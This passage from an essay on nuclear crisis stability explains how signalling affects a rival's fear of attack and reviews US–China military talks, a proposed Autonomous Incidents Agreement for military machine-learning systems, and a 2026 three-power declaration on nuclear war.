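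A reassuring message is less useful when the rival suspects a deliberate attack, because an attacker would send one too. Suppose the rival thinks an attack is 60% likely, and that a peaceful leader would always send reassurance while an attacker would send it 90% of the time. Receiving the message then lowers the rival's estimate only to 57%. If the leader instead moves its bombers and attack submarines away, which a peaceful leader might do 80% of the time and an attacker 10%, the estimate falls to 16%.

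Military talks deal more directly with the steps that caused trouble in the invented crisis. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that the two militaries were also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but that differing views within the US administration had slowed progress.

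Horowitz proposes building on such talks with an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to stop dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems their militaries deploy, so that a malfunction would be less likely to look like an attack. Neither side would have to reveal how it tracks launchers, which makes the agreement easier to accept than most arms control but also limits how much it could reduce fear of a disarming strike.

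On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and that none must ever be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February without a successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. If the dialogue takes place, the three governments could usefully discuss advance notice of launcher dispersals and a promise not to interfere with warning satellites, neither of which would require them to agree on who is ahead in AI.
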